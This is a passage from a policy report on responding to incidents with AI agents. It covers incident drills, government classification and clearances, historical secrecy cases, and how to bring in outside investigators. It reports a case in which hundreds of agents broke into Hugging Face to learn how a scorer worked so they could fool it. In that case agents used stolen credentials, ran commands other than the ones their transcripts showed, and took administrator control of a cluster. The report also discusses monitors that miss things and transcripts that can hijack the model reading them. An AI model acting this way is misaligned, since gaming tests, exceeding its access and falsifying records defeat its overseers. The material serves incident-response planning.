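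The pressure rules from 15 July could be a model for filling it. The parties could agree beforehand on a few observations and the action each one triggers. For example, if an agent uses a password that nobody gave it, the duty engineer stops the run. If a copy appears in a cloud account, the provider isolates that account before informing the command. If isolation would interrupt essential services, a named official decides whether to go ahead, or a named deputy does at night. The thresholds will sometimes be wrong, as the expected pressure was in 2010, so each should have a time limit, after which the command looks at the evidence again.

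### A drill that exposes the gaps

Rehearsal helped in the Gulf. Before fitting the final cap, BP ran through the whole operation on land and practised removing bolts from a discarded length of pipe on the seabed. Its chief operating officer for exploration called the installation the best operation of the containment effort.

An AI developer could rehearse the invented case in one evening with its cloud provider, a company playing the victim, the national agency and two outside researchers. Those taking part should be the people who would do the jobs in a real incident, not their deputies from the policy office. They should use real phone numbers and inboxes, and mark every message as an exercise. Only the organisers should see the script.

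| Time | What the organisers introduce | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 19:00 | An engineer receives a log showing an unexplained password | Whether someone takes command and stops the run |
| 19:30 | The victim tries to report an intrusion through the developer's public contacts | Whether the report reaches the commander |
| 20:15 | The developer counts three affected machines and the cloud provider counts forty | Who decides which number to plan for |
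| 21:00 | A researcher needs one page of a transcript | Whether approval takes minutes or hours |
| 21:30 | A copy appears in an account that serves a hospital, and the developer's lead can't be reached | Who orders the shutdown, and under what authority |
| 22:00 | A reporter asks about a rogue agent | Whether the organisations give conflicting answers |

At 22:30 the organisers stop the exercise and ask everyone, separately, who was in command at 21:30. If the answers differ, the agreement needs rewriting. They also ask what each person knew and when, then compare the answers with the log. Information got around the controls wherever someone knew a secret that the log doesn't show them receiving, and the controls were too tight wherever someone lacked a fact they needed. The participants should correct the plan within a week or two and run the drill again with a different script, at least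 once with the usual commander absent.

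## Decide whether to classify the response

A developer's labels, contracts and embargoes bind only the people who accept them. A government can also classify information about an incident, which adds the threat of criminal penalties for leaking it. Classification may deter some leaks, and it lets agencies discuss intelligence with the responders they have cleared. But it also shuts out most people who understand AI systems, often for months, unless an official makes an exception.

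### What a government can classify

The main US rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official with written authority may classify information only if the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls it. The information must also fall into a listed category, and the official must be able to describe the damage a leak would do to national security. The categories include cryptology, technological matters relating to national security, and infrastructure vulnerabilities, so many parts of an AI incident file could qualify. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify the information, the official must leave it unclassified.

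The first condition matters most to a developer. Its own logs don't become classifiable just because an official wants them kept secret, although an agency's analysis of those logs would be classifiable. Information about nuclear weapon design is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes it secret from the moment anyone produces it. No such law covers AI, so officials who want a developer to keep quiet about its own discoveries usually have to ask, or write secrecy into a contract.

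*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that at least three developers told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration appears to have asked them in 2026 to pause, partly for fear that China would steal the work, and the request stayed secret for months. Reuters then reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, according to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). Two days later, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA disputed this account. Such a clearance rule, if adopted, could exclude some of the researchers whose discoveries prompted it.

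Officials can classify only part of the response. The order requires them to mark which portions of a document are classified and, where practicable, to put a small classified portion in a separate addendum. It also forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. This rule is similar to the reputation test for a developer's own secrets.

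A June 2026 executive order on frontier models took this partial approach. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that the order classifies the tests of a model's hacking ability and the threshold at which a model comes under the order, but not the voluntary framework built around them. Fortune (2026) reported only that officials "may" classify the tests. The White House still didn't publish the framework, and a source told Fortune that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it. A small developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether the order covers its model.

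### How long a clearance takes

To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know. For defence contractors, the whole clearance process takes an average of 243 days for Top Secret and 197 for Secret, according to the latest figures from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. At both levels, the decision takes longer than the investigation before it.

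The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives much lower figures, 60 days and 40 days, but they cover only the investigation and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. All such figures are approximate. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes that inspectors general have found agencies recording clearance times inaccurately.

If OpenAI had applied for a Secret clearance for an outside specialist on 19 July, the day its monitoring tool raised the alert, and the application had taken the average time, it would have finished on 1 February 2027. OpenAI shut down the last version of the model ten days after the alert.

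There are quicker routes. The Council reports that the Department of War takes about two days to accept someone who already holds a suitable clearance. Agencies can also make a preliminary decision while the investigation continues, and their target for most Secret-level posts is 25 days by late 2028. The earlier model of twenty insiders and ten outsiders gives an idea of what each wait would cost. The insiders work alone at a rate of *s* = 0.05 per day for *w* days, then the outsiders arrive and double the rate. The mean time to a solution is

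(1 − e^(−*sw*))/*s* + e^(−*sw*)/(2*s*)

| How the outsiders get access | Wait in days | Mean days to a solution |
|---|---|---|
| They need no clearance | 0 | 10 |
| They already hold one | 2 | 11 |
| Preliminary decision, at the target speed | 25 | 17 |
| New Secret clearance, at the current average | 197 | 20 |

Outside experts who need a new clearance add almost nothing to a classified response, so almost all the benefit of calling in outsiders comes from those the government cleared before the incident.

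Under the contractor rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a developer may not use clearance requests to build up "a cache of cleared employees". It may request clearances only for its own employees and consultants, and a consultant must normally read classified material on the company's premises. OpenAI's job advertisement *Personnel Security Specialist* describes a team that obtains clearances for employees on classified programmes, so some OpenAI staff have them, but they may not be the people who trained the model involved in the incident.

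A government could get round this with a standing contract for incident response, under which named researchers at each developer and a few outside groups do work such as drills and reviews of past incidents. That work would justify clearing them in advance. The US government is short of cleared people too. In September, CISA had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

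### Foreign staff and academics

Foreign citizens can't get a US clearance, according to *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* from DCSA, the agency that runs most background investigations. They can get only a *limited access authorisation*, which covers one project and goes no higher than Secret. The application needs a senior official's endorsement, an official decision that the information may be shared with the person's country, and the kind of investigation used for Top Secret.

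The contractor rules reserve this for rare cases where a project urgently needs someone's unusual skills and no suitable American is readily available. Even then, it doesn't cover intelligence or communications-security information. A foreign cryptographer, however skilled, would therefore probably be of little use in a classified response to an encryption incident.

It is uncertain how many people classification would exclude. *Voices of Innovation*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Many may since have become citizens, and naturalised citizens can get clearances. Figures for individual companies are not public, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, but the share of immigrants at a particular laboratory can be very high. All 11 researchers whom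 Meta first named to its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were immigrants, seven of them born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

American academics face more practical obstacles. About 74 percent of the top researchers in CSET's study held university posts while publishing their work. A professor who joins a classified response may have to work away from the university's computers, can't discuss the problem with foreign students, and may need official approval before publishing anything related. Some would accept these restrictions for a month but not for a decade.

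### Who can lift the secrecy

A developer can't declassify an agency's information, even when it concerns the developer's own model. Under the Obama administration's order, that power belongs to the official who classified the information, that official's successor or supervisor, or someone to whom the agency has delegated the power. The Director of National Intelligence can also declassify information about intelligence sources and methods. A leak doesn't declassify information, so cleared responders may be unable to confirm details that have already been widely reported.

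The classifying official must set an expiry date or event at the start. If no earlier one is possible, the default is ten years, with a maximum of 25 in most cases. Anyone with authorised access who thinks the classification is wrong may challenge it, and can appeal to a panel whose decisions only the president can overturn. That is too slow for an emergency. The panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, more than half of them because agencies had missed their own deadlines, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). (ISOO is the office that oversees the classification system.)

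The order has a much faster provision for admitting people. When there is an imminent threat to life or the defence of the homeland requires it, an agency head or anyone the head designates may disclose classified information to people who would otherwise be ineligible. The official must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and the information stays classified. The wording does not limit this to citizens. But an AI agent moving through a company's servers may not look like a threat to life on the first evening, when outside help would be most useful.

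### Compartments and a colloquium in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs, combined strict compartments with fairly free discussion. General Leslie Groves, who commanded it, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. He thought this also improved efficiency by making people "stick to their knitting". But Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico where the bombs were designed, held a weekly colloquium where scientific staff could hear about problems outside their own groups. Groves disliked this but accepted it. In exchange, the scientists lived in isolation behind a fence, and army censors read their mail.

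Some scientists helped start US nuclear secrecy, which began before Groves took charge. *Restricted Data* (Wellerstein, 2021), a history of that secrecy, traces it to physicists who stopped publishing on fission and to civilian administrators who were dividing up the work before the army took over.

The physicist Richard Feynman gave the best-known account of how the compartments hindered work in *Los Alamos from Below*, a 1975 lecture. One of his examples was a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing what the calculations were for. They had solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they solved nine in three months. The group had also changed its leader and learned to run several problems at once, so the briefing can't explain all of the ninefold increase in speed.

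In his other example, secrecy was more dangerous. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was enriching uranium, or raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A bare sphere of highly enriched metal must weigh about 50 kilograms to sustain one, but in water, which slows the neutrons, less than one kilogram can be enough. According to Feynman, officers at Oak Ridge knew roughly how much metal a bomb needed but not what effect water had, and the workers did not know what they were making. The physicist Emilio Segrè, visiting from Los Alamos, saw them moving tanks of uranium solution and realised that more highly enriched batches could start a chain reaction and kill people nearby. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain, and told him to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood the danger.

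Feynman was a practised storyteller recalling events from thirty years before, so the dialogue he reports may not be reliable. But *Feynman's War* (Galison, 1998), which uses wartime documents, confirms that he drew up rules for storing uranium safely at Oak Ridge. The plant had no such accident during the war.

The Oak Ridge workers needed to know one physical fact about water, not the design of the bomb, but the people who controlled the secret had not realised that this fact mattered for safety. The same could easily happen in an AI incident. An engineer told only to wipe a server may not know that the agent has hidden a program that will restart the agent elsewhere when the server disappears. Someone who understands the whole problem should therefore check what the people in each compartment need to know to work safely.

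### The spies whom neither arrangement stopped

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to the project with a British team. British security had vetted him, and Groves relied on its assurance. In New York in 1944, Fuchs passed the Soviet Union information on uranium enrichment. He then moved to Los Alamos and passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American who had joined Los Alamos at 18, independently gave the Soviets information about the same bomb. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, used a close copy of that bomb.

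The open discussion at Los Alamos probably made spying easier, but Fuchs needed much of what he stole for his job. Compartments didn't stop George Koval, a Soviet agent who worked as a health physicist at Oak Ridge and later at a plant in Dayton, Ohio. His job was radiation safety, which took him into many parts of both sites.

Excluding foreigners would have kept Fuchs out, but not Hall or Koval, who were both born in the United States. The project would also have lost James Tuck, another member of the British team, who proposed the explosive lenses that helped make the plutonium bomb work. A developer that relies on nationality to judge loyalty faces the same trade-off.

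The comparison is weaker on the consequences of a leak. The Soviet Union needed four years and a huge industrial effort to turn what Fuchs gave it in 1945 into a bomb. Someone who steals model weights has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it. Groves's approach is therefore the better guide for weights, and as few people as possible should be able to copy them. Oppenheimer's approach suits the question of why the model behaved as it did, because a researcher can help answer it without taking a copy of the weights.

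### A known flaw at Chernobyl

Before the Chernobyl disaster of 26 April 1986, a warning existed but did not change what operators did. In December 1983, engineers starting up a reactor of the same type, the RBMK, at Ignalina in Lithuania found a flaw in its shutdown system. Each control rod had a graphite section attached below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a rod dropped from its highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which could briefly raise the power there instead of lowering it. At Chernobyl, almost all the rods were out when the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the flaw contributed to the surge that destroyed the reactor.

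*INSAG-7* (1992), the revised account by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, found that the chief designer had told the other RBMK plants about the effect. He promised design changes but didn't make them, and the plants did not adopt the procedures he recommended. People widely believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The advisers also criticised the poor exchange of safety information between operators and designers, and noted that accidents in 1975 and 1982 had revealed weaknesses in these reactors.

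Secrecy was therefore only part of the problem. A letter reached the plants, but the operators on duty had no rule that reflected the danger. Something similar happened at OpenAI in July, when leaders restarted the evaluations without knowing what an internal team had seen in May. Declassifying a warning, or sending it to a company's security office, won't help unless someone turns it into an instruction for the people running the system.

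### What the CIA and FBI did not share

By January 2000 the CIA had tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected al-Qaeda members in Malaysia and knew that he held a US visa. In March it learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. According to *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), the CIA did not put the men on a watchlist or tell the FBI about Hazmi's journey at the time. The FBI began looking for Mihdhar only in late August 2001. It treated the search as routine and gave it to an agent handling his first counterterrorism lead. Both men helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon on 11 September.

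A separate failure came from "the wall", a set of rules that limited contact between intelligence staff and criminal investigators. An experienced FBI agent offered to help with the search, but an analyst told him that the wall forbade it. The Commission found that she had misunderstood the rules.

The Commission argued that need-to-know assumes somebody can tell in advance who will need information. It wanted agencies to reward sharing, and to write intelligence reports so that they could share the facts without revealing the secret sources. It thought detaining the two men could have derailed the plot, but it did not claim that better sharing would certainly have stopped the attacks.

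This argument applies well to AI incidents, but the remedy is harder to transfer. The CIA and FBI belonged to the same government, had cleared staff and answered to a president who could order them to cooperate. A developer, a foreign victim and a university have no common superior. Once a US agency has classified information, sending it to a foreign government requires a legal basis, a presidential direction or the agency's consent, so even a short warning to a foreign agency like Services Australia could be delayed until someone approves it.

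### Manning and Snowden

Wider sharing also has risks. After 2001 the State Department made many of its diplomatic cables available on a military network that hundreds of thousands of people could use. Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of them, along with military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, and gave them to the website WikiLeaks in 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* reports that WikiLeaks published more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents. The State Department then withdrew its cables from the network, so the network's other users lost access to them.

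In 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists classified documents about surveillance programmes, including PRISM. He held a clearance, and his work as a system administrator gave him unusually wide access. His disclosures led to a 2015 court ruling that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records went beyond what Congress had authorised. Classification had kept the public from challenging that programme.

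Both cases are better evidence against allowing bulk copying than against letting many people read the files. Manning needed some of those files for work, but nowhere near a quarter of a million cables. Letting a hundred researchers read one page of a transcript on a supervised screen is much less risky than letting one administrator download the whole file. After Snowden, the NSA began to require two people for some of its administrators' most sensitive actions. Developers could apply the same rule to weights and complete incident files.

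AI companies already have reason to worry about insiders. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cites researchers who said an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI showed the need for tighter limits on employees' access. Classification would raise the penalty for leaking, but Manning and Snowden both leaked classified material knowing the penalties.

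### Nothing, a part or the whole

An agency should start by asking what classification would protect that a contract or a TLP label could not. It should then ask whether the cleared people it can reach tonight can end the incident. If they can't, every fact it classifies will delay the response.

| Choice | When it makes sense | What uncleared responders get |
|---|---|---|
| Classify nothing | The main dangers are copied attacks, lost trade secrets or bad publicity, and the developer's staff are doing most of the work | Whatever their task requires, under contracts and labels |
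| Classify a part | The agency adds intelligence, or the incident exposes a weakness in military or other national security systems | The technical facts and the action to take, without the secret source or target |
| Classify the whole | Even a hint that the incident happened would cause grave damage, and a cleared team has all the skills it needs | Only safety instructions, so the agency must be sure it doesn't need these people |

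The first option should be the default for an incident at a private developer. The third will rarely suit such an incident, because many uncleared employees will know about it before any official does. It fits better when a government's own model misbehaves on a closed military network.

In the invented case, the agency would classify nothing on the first evening. Suppose that on the second day an intercepted message shows that a foreign state is watching the server the agent entered. The agency should classify the intercept but immediately give the developer and the victim an unclassified instruction to move their discussions off that server and change its passwords. It should leave what the twenty employees already know unclassified so that they can keep working.

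The agency should set any classification to expire on a stated event, such as the repair reaching most users, with a fixed latest date in case that event never happens. The ten-year default is far too long for most incident files. A review every 30 days would also force someone to explain why the secrecy is still necessary.

Before any incident, the agency should name one official and a night-time deputy who can admit experts. Both need delegated authority to make emergency disclosures and to declassify, so that they can release an unclassified version if the threat is too uncertain to meet the emergency test. They should have a list of specialists already checked for conflicts of interest and a short non-disclosure agreement ready to sign. A reasonable target is to decide each request within an hour. If the official refuses to admit an expert, the log should record why, and who will do the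 expert's work instead.

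## Bring in outside experts: whom to call and on what terms

An official who can admit an expert within an hour still needs to know whom to admit. In the invented case, the developer already has the names of two experts. But most incidents will need several kinds of knowledge, and few people have more than one.

### Which skills, and where to find them

| Skill | Question it answers | Where to find it | What the expert must see |
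|---|---|---|---|
| Training and behaviour of models | Why did the agent do this, and would other copies do it too? | The developer's training teams, rival developers, research groups such as METR and Redwood Research | Transcripts with the model's reasoning, and ideally the model itself |
| Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations | Does the reasoning the model wrote down match what drove its actions? | Large developers, universities | The model weights |
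| Digital forensics | Which machines did the agent reach, and what did it leave there? | Security firms, the victim's staff, national cyber agencies | Disk and memory copies, network logs |
| The sector harmed | What will break if we switch this off? | Hospitals, banks, grid operators and their regulators | A list of the affected systems |
| Crisis law | What may responders inspect, shut down or pass on? | Law firms, the developer's own lawyers | The facts behind each decision |

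Sector experts usually need to know the fewest secrets. A hospital engineer can advise on a shutdown without knowing how the agent got in. Interpretability researchers need the most dangerous information, so they should work on the developer's machines.

Specialists in model behaviour are probably the hardest to find at short notice. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside those companies. A group that already knows several developers can start quickly, but more than one of them may want its help in the same week.

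### The order of the calls

Responders should first call people who can stop the harm or save evidence that is about to disappear. People who can explain the AI's behaviour come next, and people who will judge the company's conduct can come last. In the invented case, the order might be as follows.

| When | Whom to call | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | The forensics firm on contract and a lawyer on call | Restarting a machine can erase evidence, and staff need advice before they touch another company's data |
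| First night | The two behaviour specialists and the maker of the flawed software | Nobody can explain the agent's movements, and copies may be running |
| First day | Someone who knows the victim's sector | A shutdown may interrupt services that other people need |
| First week | Interpretability researchers | The developer needs time to prepare an isolated copy of the model |
| From the second week | Reviewers who took no part in the response | The evidence is safe and staff have time for questions |

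The call to the behaviour specialists should move up to the first hour if the developer's own researchers can't be reached, and so should the call to the sector expert if the agent is already in the systems of a hospital or power company.

OpenAI called its behaviour specialists late by this standard. It agreed terms with METR on 29 July, nine days after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach and on the day its staff shut down the last version of the model, so the outside researchers could help explain the incident but not contain it. A specialist called on 20 July might have asked at once which other runs used the same model, a question OpenAI took nine days to settle. OpenAI's own staff could have asked that too, so it is hard to know whether an earlier call would have helped.

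### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their terms and findings. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, though almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They had about 1,300 transcripts containing the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

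On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample can show how the attack worked, but it is a poor guide to how many agents used the board or why they joined. The investigators noted these gaps in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. On the third visit, they also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had thought was a stage in the agents' project, was the name of an agent.

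About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that, according to the researchers, the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Media accounts had commonly described the attack less specifically, as an attempt to cheat on a test. Within hours of finding one another, the agents knew how to generate the answers. But many had tasks that nobody could complete by the permitted method, and they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, although OpenAI had never built in such a check.

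To prevent a repeat, a developer that thought the agents were trying to get the answers might only guard the answers better, which would not stop agents that already have them and are trying to hide where they came from. Removing the impossible tasks would address the motive more directly. The team also reported that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, so a clearer instruction alone might not have stopped them.

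The investigators found that some of their evidence was false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. All the examples they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Agents also had administrator control of the cluster that hosted the message board by 19 July, and the investigators' copy of the board dated from 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the messages. Responders in another incident should still compare an agent's transcript with records the agent could not reach, such as network logs held by a cloud provider.

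The agreement excluded some of the most important questions. The team did not assess whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement also excluded how far the security breach extended, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how good its investigation and repairs were. The team had only some of the access that METR, according to the news site The Decoder, has said investigators need after an incident.

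| Access METR recommends | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps, and no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | Training was out of scope |

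OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it prevented anyone from testing whether it would do the same thing again under slightly different conditions. To allow such tests, a developer could keep one copy on a machine with no network connection and require two people to be present whenever someone runs it.

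METR also disclosed that it depends on good relations with developers and knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It acknowledged that this pressure affected some choices during drafting and redaction, but stood by its conclusions. The published findings are unflattering to OpenAI, which suggests that the pressure did limited damage. But the investigation's scope had already excluded the questions most likely to embarrass the company.

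### CrowdStrike's different job

OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike as an adviser to validate key findings and help identify changes to technology, policies and procedures. CrowdStrike sells such services, so it presumably charged for them. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI.

A commercial adviser has practical advantages in the first hours because it can keep staff on call, carry insurance and sign a contract that lets it see almost anything. The developer can be open with the adviser because it normally controls what the adviser publishes. But that control makes the adviser's approval less useful to outsiders, who also know that the adviser may want to be hired again.

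METR could publish under its own name but could not assess OpenAI's security repairs or its handling of the response. What the public knows about both still comes mainly from OpenAI's own report. CrowdStrike's work gives that report some support, but a separate report from CrowdStrike would have given it more.

### Terms to settle before the incident

The table shows how the main terms are likely to affect a response.

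| Term | Speed | Leak risk | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement signed in advance | Saves hours of negotiation | Lower | Lower if it stops the expert from warning people in danger |
| Declaration of conflicts of interest | Little delay if experts update it yearly | Lower if it reveals ties to a rival | Higher |
| Secure room or supervised screen | Slower, since the expert may have to travel | Much lower | Lower if the developer monitors every search |
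| Limits on copying | Slower, since experts can't use their own tools | Much lower | Lower if only the developer keeps the evidence |
| Right to publish | Slower if lawyers negotiate it during the incident | Higher without a check for dangerous details | Much higher |
| Pay | Faster, because experts can drop other work | Little effect | Lower if the developer can withhold it |
| Protection from liability | Faster, because experts can answer without consulting a lawyer | Little effect | Higher, if it also covers unwelcome advice |

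Some of these drawbacks are easy to reduce. An expert's independence suffers less if the developer pays a fixed fee, whatever the expert concludes, than if it can negotiate the fee afterwards. If the developer fears copying, a third party could hold a sealed copy of the evidence in case of a later dispute. The confidentiality agreement should allow an expert to warn a victim or an authority about an imminent danger if the developer refuses to. Liability protection should cover honest mistakes but not deliberate leaks. Some of the oil companies' advisers in the Gulf feared being held liable for honest mistakes.

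Publication terms are harder to settle. A veto would let the company suppress an unwelcome report, but an unlimited right to publish could make a working attack public. METR lets companies redact non-public information, then states at the top of its report whether any redactions mattered to its conclusions. OpenAI let METR publish verbatim only thirty of the more than 100 extracts of the models' reasoning in its private report. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases so readers could see where the wording had changed. Future agreements could add a time limit, such as seven days for the developer to object to a passage and explain why in writing.

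The July investigation suggests two more terms a lawyer might not think of. Experts should have the right to return when new evidence appears, since METR's team relied on OpenAI's invitations for its second and third visits. Experts should also have suitable tools, since OpenAI's safeguards against hacking interfered with the team's analysis until the company provided a model without them.

### How independent the experts need to be

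In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside.

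This is a serious objection to relying on METR to judge a developer. It matters less when responders need help stopping an agent, because they can check the advice by seeing whether it works. A specialist with no connections to any AI company may also be almost impossible to find at short notice. A developer should therefore use different people for the containment and the later review. Anyone who helped plan the containment should give evidence to the review but not write it.

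The terms at Anthropic have since improved in one respect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that six evaluators would be able to publish without a company veto. Anthropic also wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they assess. Social ties are harder to regulate, but readers could take them into account if they were publicly declared.

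### What reviewers see and the public doesn't

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much a judgement can depend on private evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of a report that Anthropic had published in August. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

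The public version was 186 pages long, according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), so readers could easily have assumed it left out little of importance.

A similar difference emerged in November. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the two versions' accounts of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two, though Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

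METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Yet Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the information could help other AI developers progress faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

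In both comparisons, the private evidence was less reassuring than the public evidence. Two examples from one company can't establish how often this happens, but there is reason to expect it elsewhere, because a developer can have a good security reason to withhold a description of weak monitoring. The published account then makes the monitoring look better than it is. People who have only public evidence should be less confident in reassurances about monitoring or security. They should also give weight to a reviewer who has read the full file, if the reviewer explains what the company removed.

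During an incident, a developer's public statement is a poor basis for deciding whether containment has worked. The responding agency should have at least one technically competent person read the underlying records.

Preparing those records can itself reveal missed incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic announced three break-ins by its models after an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 test transcripts. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a subsequent search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

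### AI models as outside help

Three people could not have read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). METR gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and thought this kind of investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without them.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which was used to analyze the transcripts, had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Other analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data or invented differences between two datasets. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident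 that it would have noticed.

A model from another company might be less likely to share the suspect model's faults, but using it discloses the evidence to that company, which may keep a copy. A transcript labelled TLP:RED therefore can't go into a commercial chatbot without the sender's permission, even if the responder thinks of the chatbot as a tool. The developer should agree with the other company in advance on how long it may keep the material, who there may read it, and whether it may use it for training.

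Responders can avoid this disclosure by running a downloadable model on their own machines. They also avoid depending on a supplier whose safeguards may block questions about an attack. However, the model may be less capable than the best commercial ones, and responders need to have powerful computers ready before the incident. Because text in a transcript can hijack the model that reads it, that model should have no internet access and no ability to change the original evidence.

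Whichever model they choose, responders can measure how much it misses. They can insert known suspicious passages into a copy of the transcripts and ask the model to find them. If it finds all of *k* passages, the upper limit on its miss rate, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

A model that finds all 20 inserted passages could still miss up to 14% of the real ones. Finding all 60 in a larger test lowers that limit to about 5%. This assumes the inserted passages are as hard to find as the real ones, so a specialist should write them. The test also can't detect a model that reports ordinary misconduct but conceals something it has a reason to hide. To catch that, people need to read a random sample themselves, and a second model should check the first.

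### Government experts and hired auditors

Some governments have their own specialists. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests advanced models and reported an incident during its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. A developer could call such an institute for technical help as well as to report an incident.

In the United States it is less clear whom to call. On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, pointed out that CISA was absent from the project. The criticism is reasonable, because CISA's job is to protect infrastructure from cyberattacks. But the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA show that all three agencies have people working on AI incidents. Until the task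 force has proved that it can reach these people at night, developers should get names and phone numbers directly from each agency.

Outside auditors may soon be another source of help. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December 2026 to hire them under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply. Anthropic says the accord calls for "independent external auditors or evaluators", which could mean a group like METR or a firm that is good at checking procedures but has never investigated a model's behaviour.

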